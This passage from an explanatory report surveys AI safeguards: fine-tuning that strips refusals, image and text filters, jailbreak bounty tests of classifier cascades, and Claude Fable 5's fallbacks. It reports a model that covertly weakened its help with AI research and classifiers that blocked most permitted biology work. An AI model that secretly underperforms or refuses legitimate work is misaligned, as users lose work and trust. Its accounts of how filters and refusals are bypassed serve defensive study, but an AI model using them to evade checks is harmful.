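| Hostile, MMA collection | 88.0% | 30.1% | 40.6% | 7.5% |
| Hostile, RAB collection | 100% | 67.4% | 8.4% | 20.0% |

PAIR did best on ordinary prompts, but it still failed on a fifth of the prompts in the hardest collection, and RECE beat it on two of the three collections of hostile prompts. PAIR preserved the rest of the picture slightly better than ESD and clearly better than RECE. When human judges compared it with ESD, RECE and a fourth method, they preferred PAIR's pictures 49.2% of the time. For harmless prompts, its pictures matched their descriptions slightly less well than those of any other method compared.

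PAIR also reduced imitation of Van Gogh's style. The original model produced recognisable imitations for about 60% of the relevant prompts, compared with 1% after PAIR. ESD lowered the rate to 0.7% but changed the pictures more.

These results are better than those of earlier methods. In *Espresso*, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) compared six methods that erase concepts by fine-tuning. They found that all six sacrificed either effectiveness or image quality, and that hostile prompts could defeat them. They preferred a separate filter that checks finished pictures and leaves the model unchanged.

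### How long each safeguard survives fine-tuning

Researchers measure durability by fine-tuning a protected model and checking how quickly the unwanted ability returns. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. Step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable because the batches and the data vary.

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply | Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% |
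| Circuit breaking and similar methods | Earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed | Fine-tuning undid them within several hundred steps, or fewer |
| Filtering biology texts before training | O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of the missing subject | Models stayed substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps |
| Concept erasure with PAIR | Kim and colleagues used hostile prompts | They did not measure fine-tuning |

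The effect of filtering training data probably lasts longer than that of fine-tuning, because a filtered model never had the harmful knowledge and has to learn it from new examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour superficially and leaves the underlying abilities in place, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back.

The difference also matters for honest users, because companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents without intending to remove a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models learned nothing more about biological threats.

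Still, the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody has established how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

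A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing, the two models scored about the same on biology. If a fact appears in dozens of documents, a model can still learn it from half of them, which may explain why *Deep Ignorance* found a large effect and OpenAI did not. The studies also differ in model size and tests, so they do not settle how complete a filter has to be.

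### Harmful information in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to read. If the prompt includes a passage on virology, a filtered model can still answer a question about it by finding the relevant sentence and applying what it knows about language and ordinary science.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Models that also had circuit breaking did badly even then, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

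How much this weakens filtering depends on where the information comes from. If a model finds it with a simple web search, the user could have found it too, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little. That seems to understate the risk with long technical documents, since a novice may find a paper but not understand it. A capable model could explain the paper, combine it with others and answer questions about what went wrong.

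The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A company could train a model on data that excludes dangerous biology, then connect it to a database on the subject only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. This would reduce a drawback of filtering, which otherwise takes the knowledge away from everyone.

### Testing the worst case before release

Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so tests of a model's released version underestimate what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse itself before deciding whether to publish it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could bring the model up to what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In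 biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own methods and gave it a web browser. They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields.

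The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model already complied with the requests in these tests, and it mostly failed through general faults such as giving up too early. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

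OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released version. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The method estimates risk much more accurately than counting refusals does, but an attacker might still do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and that putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. They also did not fine-tune the rival models for misuse, but this probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine the decision.

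A more serious weakness is that the second question compares each model only with those already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding a small risk, could together reach a dangerous level, so developers also need to consider absolute risk. Open-weight models have since advanced quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched a hosted model Anthropic had released in June, despite Moonshot's cuts. The next developer to ask whether its model goes beyond what is already available will have to compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

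## Filtering what people ask of image generators and what comes out

A company that hosts its image generator can check each request before the model generates an image, and each image before the user sees it, in addition to any safeguards it has trained into the model. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026), so software has to do almost all of this checking.

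### From request to picture

OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the checks in place at launch for requests to alter a photograph uploaded to ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its products and restricts what users it believes to be under 18 can generate.

Safer, a tool from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, then compares the photograph with fingerprints of known CSAM. If it finds a confirmed match, OpenAI rejects the file, reports it to NCMEC and bans the user. The fingerprints come from Thorn's library and OpenAI's child safety team, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*. A Thorn classifier also looks for abuse images that nobody has listed yet, and another classifier estimates whether the photograph shows a child. At launch, OpenAI did not let users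 edit realistic photographs of children.

ChatGPT's language model reads the request and can refuse to pass it to the image generator, or change the wording first. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 generator, ChatGPT rewrote users' descriptions partly to keep them within the company's rules.

If the language model forwards the request, text and image classifiers can still block it before the generator starts. After the image is generated, classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and a reasoning monitor check it. OpenAI trained the monitor, a model that takes in both text and images, to reason about the company's content rules. If the image passes, the user receives it with a mark identifying it as AI-generated.

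Requests to Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, go through broadly the same stages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the reasoning monitor now checks the user's text and photographs as well as the finished picture. OpenAI also analyses the photograph and text together. This matters for edits, where a photograph of a colleague and a short instruction can each look harmless even when the combined request is abusive.

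Image generators can also write legible text and draw technical diagrams, so they could in principle produce dangerous instructions. OpenAI tested this by asking Images 2.5 questions about biology and hacking and having it draw its working and answer in a picture. The model stayed below the company's High threshold in both subjects, but OpenAI applied its biology filters anyway. Automated systems and human reviewers also search past activity for signs of biological misuse, and the company suspends some of the accounts they identify.

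In November 2026, OpenAI added a warning for people who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warning explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. Starting with a pause seems reasonable when the evidence is a typed request, because software can misread a request more easily than it can wrongly match a file to known abuse material.

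### Stable Diffusion's original filter

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 was much simpler and checked only the finished picture. CLIP, the model LAION had used to compare images with captions, turned the picture into a vector. The filter compared this vector with 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept, and blocked the picture if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's threshold.

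The filter also had a second list, of sensitive concepts. A match with one of these did not block the picture by itself, but it lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The filter therefore blocked a picture if, for at least one concept *i*,

cos(u, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

Here u is the picture's vector, cᵢ is the concept's vector and tᵢ is the concept's threshold. The adjustment a is 0.01 if the picture matches a sensitive concept and 0 otherwise. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.195. The picture normally passes, but if it also matches a sensitive concept, the threshold falls to 0.19 and the filter blocks it.

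The 17 concepts covered sexual content, so the filter ignored even very gory pictures. Its makers had published the vectors but not the words behind them, so Javier Rando and colleagues reconstructed the list for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). They also found the filter easy to bypass. Anyone running the model at home could also leave the filter out. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published by CompVis, the university research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, gives only "More information needed" for the filter's developer, languages and licence.

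The main weakness of this design is that the vector captures roughly what a picture resembles, but not what the user asked for or why. Better thresholds would not have fixed this. A reasoning monitor can also check the request and apply rules that have exceptions. For example, OpenAI allows hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures but not in pictures that praise an extremist group. A filter that only measures resemblance would treat both the same way.

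### What OpenAI's filters catch

OpenAI measured how often GPT-4o's image generator produced images that broke the rules, and how often it refused requests the rules allowed. It ran each test first with only the filters on prompts and pictures, then with the language model's refusals as well. Some prompts came from outside testers who had tried to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI generated others automatically, and wrote or collected a third set to resemble real use.

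| Prompts | Rule-breaking output, filters only | Rule-breaking output, with refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated tests | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the language model's refusals prevented about a third of the failures that the filters missed, but more than doubled wrongful refusals. On the real-world scenarios, the model's refusals made little difference to either. These scenarios also had the highest rate of rule-breaking output, perhaps because they covered a different mix of subjects. A filter that does well against hostile testers may therefore do worse in daily use.

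For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported only on prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, showed the user a prohibited picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of these prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, released in April 2026. None of the differences in this rate was statistically significant, so the improvement may be due to chance. In the sexual category, for instance, the percentages are consistent with about 193 prompts, with one prohibited picture reaching the user from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0.

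Even with these hostile prompts, Sunburst produced harmless images 77% of the time, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9% of the prompts. Excluding the harmless images, the safeguards stopped about 95% of the remaining attempts. This figure may overstate their accuracy, because some of the blocked prompts might also have produced harmless images.

By the same calculation, the safeguards missed about 0.6% of the remaining attempts at sexual images, but about 22% of those in a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Nudity is usually visible in the picture, but whether a diagram would help someone commit a crime may depend on details that only an expert would recognise.

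OpenAI published no rate of wrongful refusals for Images 2.5, although it had published one for GPT-4o. That rate matters because a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score for the share of unsafe pictures shown. Sunburst blocked slightly fewer hostile prompts than Images 2.0, which suggests that OpenAI had not simply made it stricter, but tests on hostile prompts provide little evidence of how the filters treat ordinary users.

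### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because prohibited requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even a good filter can be harmless. This holds even if one request in a thousand is prohibited, ten times the share in the earlier example. Out of a million requests, a filter that catches 95% of the prohibited ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 prohibited requests, miss 50 and block 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. A company with OpenAI's volume that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would turn away roughly 40 million a week.

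If a developer adds a second filter with the same error rates, the result depends on how the two filters work together and whether they make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Prohibited requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Either filter can block; errors are independent | 2 or 3 | about 19,900 | 95% |
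| Either filter can block; errors are identical | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Both filters must agree; errors are independent | about 98 | about 100 | 10% |

If either filter can block a request and their errors are independent, the second catches 95% of the 50 prohibited requests that the first missed, but it also wrongly blocks nearly 10,000 more harmless ones. If both filters make exactly the same errors, the second adds expense without changing any result. Real filters fall somewhere in between. If half of the 50 missed requests contain nothing that either filter can recognise, the second catches about 24 of the other 25, and 26 prohibited requests still succeed.

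Requiring both filters to agree greatly reduces the number of mistaken blocks but nearly doubles the number of prohibited requests that succeed. This may be acceptable for violent cartoons, but not for CSAM. A company can also let either filter block a picture but require both filters, or a person, to agree before it bans the user.

The GPT-4o results suggest that its safeguards tend to miss the same requests. The language model's refusals prevented about 36% of the failures that got past the filters on the outside testers' prompts, 19% on the automated tests and 4% on the real-world scenarios. If the refusals caught most prohibited requests and their errors were independent of the filters' errors, they would have prevented most of these failures. The refusals may instead have been a weak filter overall, but some overlap would be unsurprising because one company built all these safeguards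 to enforce the same rules.

Different companies can also make the same errors. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers for CSAM not yet on any list. Most platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use name Thorn's or Google's. If one of these consistently misses a certain kind of image, such images may get through on many sites.

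Replacing an old classifier with a more accurate one helps more than adding a second copy of the old one. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, developed with help from NCMEC and free to organisations OpenAI has vetted. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, raising the share of correct flags from 30% to about 58%.

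Early users of the classifier reported mixed results. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures are not directly comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a company may decide not to ban someone even when a flag is correct.

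### Age and consent

Nobody can reliably tell a person's age from a picture, because some 16-year-olds and adults look the same age. A generated person has no real age, so a filter can only estimate how old the figure appears.

OpenAI tested the age classifier for GPT-4o's image generator on nearly 4,000 images. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 images that showed a realistic child, but only 80% of the images it labelled that way did show one. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the images of realistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. Mistaking an adult for a child blocks an edit to a photograph of an adult, whereas the opposite mistake might let someone alter a picture of a real child.

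More than a quarter of the test images showed realistic children. Children would probably appear less often in everyday use, so a larger share of the classifier's "child" labels would probably be wrong. If only one upload in twenty showed a realistic child and the error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of the "child" labels would be wrong. OpenAI called the classifier highly accurate, which is fair for finding children but not for recognising adults.

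Consent is even harder to check because the picture doesn't show it. A request to undress the person in a photograph looks the same whether it comes from that person or from a stranger who copied the photograph from social media. Even a perfect classifier could detect only that the result would be a nude image of what looks like a real person.

Developers therefore use a rule that a filter can apply. For GPT-4o, OpenAI aimed to block erotic images in general, with extra safeguards against sexual images of real people, so its filters did not have to determine whether anyone had consented. This also stops adults from making such images of themselves, but that seems a minor loss compared with the harm to people who have not consented, as Grok's failure showed. A developer that wanted to allow consensual images would need evidence beyond the image, such as proof that the user is the person shown.

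OpenAI tried to block every picture of public figures in its earlier DALL·E generators, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures unless they opted out. This allows satire and educational pictures, but it leaves the people depicted responsible for opting out, and they may not know they can.

Other abuse also depends on facts that no filter can detect. OpenAI acknowledges that someone could use a person's likeness to bully them in a way only the victim would recognise. A picture of a classmate beside a particular animal might be a private joke or part of months of harassment. OpenAI relies on people to report such cases.

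### Whom and what the filters get wrong

Wrongful refusals affect some subjects much more than others. OpenAI generally allowed GPT-4o to depict violence in artistic, creative or fictional pictures. But the system refused 20.5% of the allowed requests among outside testers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate, compared with 8.3% for the filters alone. For erotic content, the rates were 11.6% and 8.8%.

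Medical pictures can resemble sexual ones. In 2023, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in the *Guardian* that image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon had rated an official photograph of a breast examination as sexual or explicit. They also found that such tools tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. These classifiers moderated existing photographs, but an image generator that used similar classifiers would probably make similar mistakes.

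Classifiers also protect some groups less well than others. OpenAI published its new CSAM classifier's results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed those images two and a half to four times as often.

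The cause is not yet clear. OpenAI depends on outside organisations for its data, and US racial categories correspond poorly to what people look like. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the results and call on it to investigate. They expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar biases, which is plausible given earlier findings about image filters. However, no other developer has published figures that would allow a comparison.

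An accurate filter can also become wrong as soon as the rules change. When OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, a classifier trained to block them would have kept blocking them until someone retrained it or switched it off. A monitor that works from a written policy should be easier to update, if it follows the new text rather than the examples it was trained on. Researchers now study how filters handle rule changes, for instance in *PolicyShiftGuard* (July 2026).

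### Marking the output

Filters do not stop people from passing off permitted images as real photographs, so developers mark their generators' output, usually with signed metadata, an invisible watermark or both.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the generator's software records where the picture came from and computes a cryptographic hash of it. The company then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An altered picture no longer matches the hash, and an altered record fails the signature check. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without it and many websites strip metadata from uploaded files.

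A watermark is part of the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for people to notice. Google trained one model to add the pattern and another to detect it, so that the pattern would survive common changes such as cropping and compression. But researchers have shown that a determined person can remove invisible watermarks. A watermark also usually carries less information than metadata, and checking it requires access to the right detector.

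OpenAI marked GPT-4o's pictures with C2PA metadata and kept an internal tool for recognising its own images. By the time it released Images 2.5, it had also added SynthID watermarks. Metadata and watermarks are stronger together than either is alone because they tend to fail for different reasons. A screenshot, for example, removes the metadata but may leave the watermark readable.

A readable mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but a missing mark does not show that it is real. The picture may have lost its mark or come from a generator that never added one. Marking also does little for the victim of a non-consensual intimate image, who may suffer just as much even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

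Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small businesses.

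The marking method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider that relies on metadata alone will struggle to call its marks robust, because a screenshot removes them and a stronger method is already widely used. It is less clear how well a watermark must withstand deliberate attempts to remove it.

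## Filtering what people ask of language models and what comes out

A filter for an image generator can check the whole picture before the user sees it. Chatbot users expect to read an answer as the model writes it, so a text filter often has to work from a partial answer and may flag dangerous text only after the user has read it.

Text also depends more on context. "How long should it dry?" is harmless in a conversation about paint but may not be in one about explosives, and a filter needs the earlier messages to tell the two apart. Someone can spread a prohibited project over many turns, so that each question looks like one a student might ask. Answers can be hard to judge too, because the danger depends on whether they are correct, how detailed they are, and whether the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

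### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited questions about a subject, so in effect it gives the user a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers reasoned that a novice would need reliable, detailed answers at almost every step of making such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice would add little.

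The method starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the restricted ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are as important as the restricted ones because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry may treat all chemistry as dangerous.

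A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreaks to some of them, and another model writes new attacks. The engineers add a lot of ordinary harmless text that they collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

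They use all this to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If *p*ₜ is its estimate after *t* tokens and θ is the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first token for which

*p*ₜ > θ

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates run 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.30. The answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been low again. One brief spike can therefore cut off a harmless answer. To discourage spikes, the engineers gradually changed what they graded the classifier on during training, from its estimate at each token to the highest estimate so far:

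(1 − ω) *p*ₜ + ω max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through. By then, a single high estimate in a harmless example counts as an error for the rest of the text.

### Two tests of two systems

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results do not all come from the same one. The first version was a prototype that Anthropic had made very strict. The company invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

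None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the standard was full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports. Many of the highest-scoring answers were long and full of tangents, so they were probably less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered a stop.

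The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 of types that were not in the classifiers' training data. The protected model blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model with refusal training alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger rise for questions about chemistry. Running the model took 23.7% more computing.

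The usable version had faced only automated attacks, because the one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was too impractical to use. The tests are still good evidence that classifiers add far more protection than refusal training. In a comparison using some of the human testers' prompts, refusal training lowered the share of successful attacks only from about 16% to 14%, while adding an input classifier lowered it to 2% and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

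Sharma and colleagues also estimated an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a process. They assumed a 60% chance at each step, matching their best tester. For a process with ten steps, the overall chance would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it probably overstates the filter's protection, because it treats the steps as independent and doesn't account for an attacker retrying a failed step.

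### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that people could still get past classifiers that judged the prompt and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced those two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which rereads the answer together with the conversation as the model writes it, since an answer that looks harmless by itself may look harmful when read with the question.

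The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair, so the team put a lighter classifier in front of it to check everything and pass on anything suspicious. This first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra compute but do not block the user.

In the final design, the first stage is a probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

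*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the model's internal numbers, **w** is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed **a**, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

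If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. Their errors are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them helps more.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
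| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system was tried on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, but none that worked on all eight.

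The saving in computation is large and convincing. The gain in security is less certain because it depends on a single jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also overstate the improvement in refusals by comparing the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the first study. When they measured the older design again, it refused 0.073% of requests, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new design or from a different way of measuring.

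Skilled attackers can also do better than the testers in a bounty programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Some jailbreaks also reduce the model's capability. Two that worked against the 2025 design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce capability less.

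Other large developers use similar cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage in OpenAI's system checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a model that uses more compute then examines those that do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for recognising objects in photographs, in which a quick first check discarded most of the picture.

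### Moderation models that anyone can attach

Most developers cannot spend months building classifiers, but they can use a ready-made one. Meta published the first version of Llama Guard, an open-weight moderation model, in December 2023. It labels a user's message or a model's reply as safe or unsafe and names the category of any unsafe content, such as violent crime or self-harm. The third version has 14 categories and officially supports eight languages, which do not include Chinese or Arabic. A developer can change the list of categories in the prompt, but Meta trained the model on its own list, so the results may be worse for categories outside that list.

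OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in October 2025 in two sizes. The developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A video game forum can allow talk of killing but forbid talk of cheating, and it can change either rule the same day. The developer can also read the model's reasoning to see which sentence of the policy caused a mistake, though the reasoning may not fully reflect how the model reached its verdict.

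This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate on a complicated risk, and that a reasoning model is slow and expensive to run on everything. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic when they compared their trained classifiers with three variants of a classifier made by prompting a larger Claude model. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Their smaller size explains part of the lower cost but does little to explain their better accuracy.

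A policy supplied at run time suits rules that change often or differ between websites. For a danger that changes little, such as nerve agents, training a classifier is probably worth the effort. A developer can also combine the two, using a small trained classifier to find doubtful messages and a reasoning model to judge them.

Both approaches are harder to apply across languages. Anthropic included translations in its training examples so that a prohibited question would still be treated as prohibited when asked in French. Developers whose users write in a language that a moderation model does not officially support have little reason to trust error rates measured in English, and need to test the model in that language before relying on it.

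### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers covered much more than earlier ones had. They screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

When a classifier detected such a request to Fable 5, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing it, and told the user. Anthropic called this a fallback and reported that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A user who triggers the filter by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the company can tolerate more false positives. But it also has to be confident that the weaker model can safely handle whatever requests it receives.

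Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin. If a jailbreak slightly narrows what the classifiers block, only requests in the margin get through. At launch, the margin for biology covered nearly the whole subject, and most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases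 but also interrupted harmless programming more often.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing, and the fix for it made the product worse for many programmers. The same reasoning applies to any filter on a hosted model. A filter on Fable 5 stops people who would not run an open model themselves, but it cannot deny a well-equipped group abilities that the group can get by downloading a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

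Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made its help with developing advanced language models less effective without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this in its technical documentation. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers accused the company of secret sabotage. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but thought the company should have dropped the limits altogether.

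A hidden limit has the advantage that an attacker cannot easily tell when the filter has flagged them. But honest users cannot tell either, and they may build on work that the system was designed to make worse. With a visible fallback, a researcher at least knows to check the answer or use another tool.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Fallbacks occur in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, but a virologist may see them all day while someone planning holidays may never see one. Even a very accurate classifier will block most of a biologist's work if it is instructed to block most of biology. The average is also up to a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, even though both figures come from the same company's classifiers. The two are not strictly comparable because a session contains many requests, but much of the gap must come from how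 much the rules cover.

In its defence, Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. It also argued that dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as this kind of research.

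In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now mostly reached Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecule design still did not. The company conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet.

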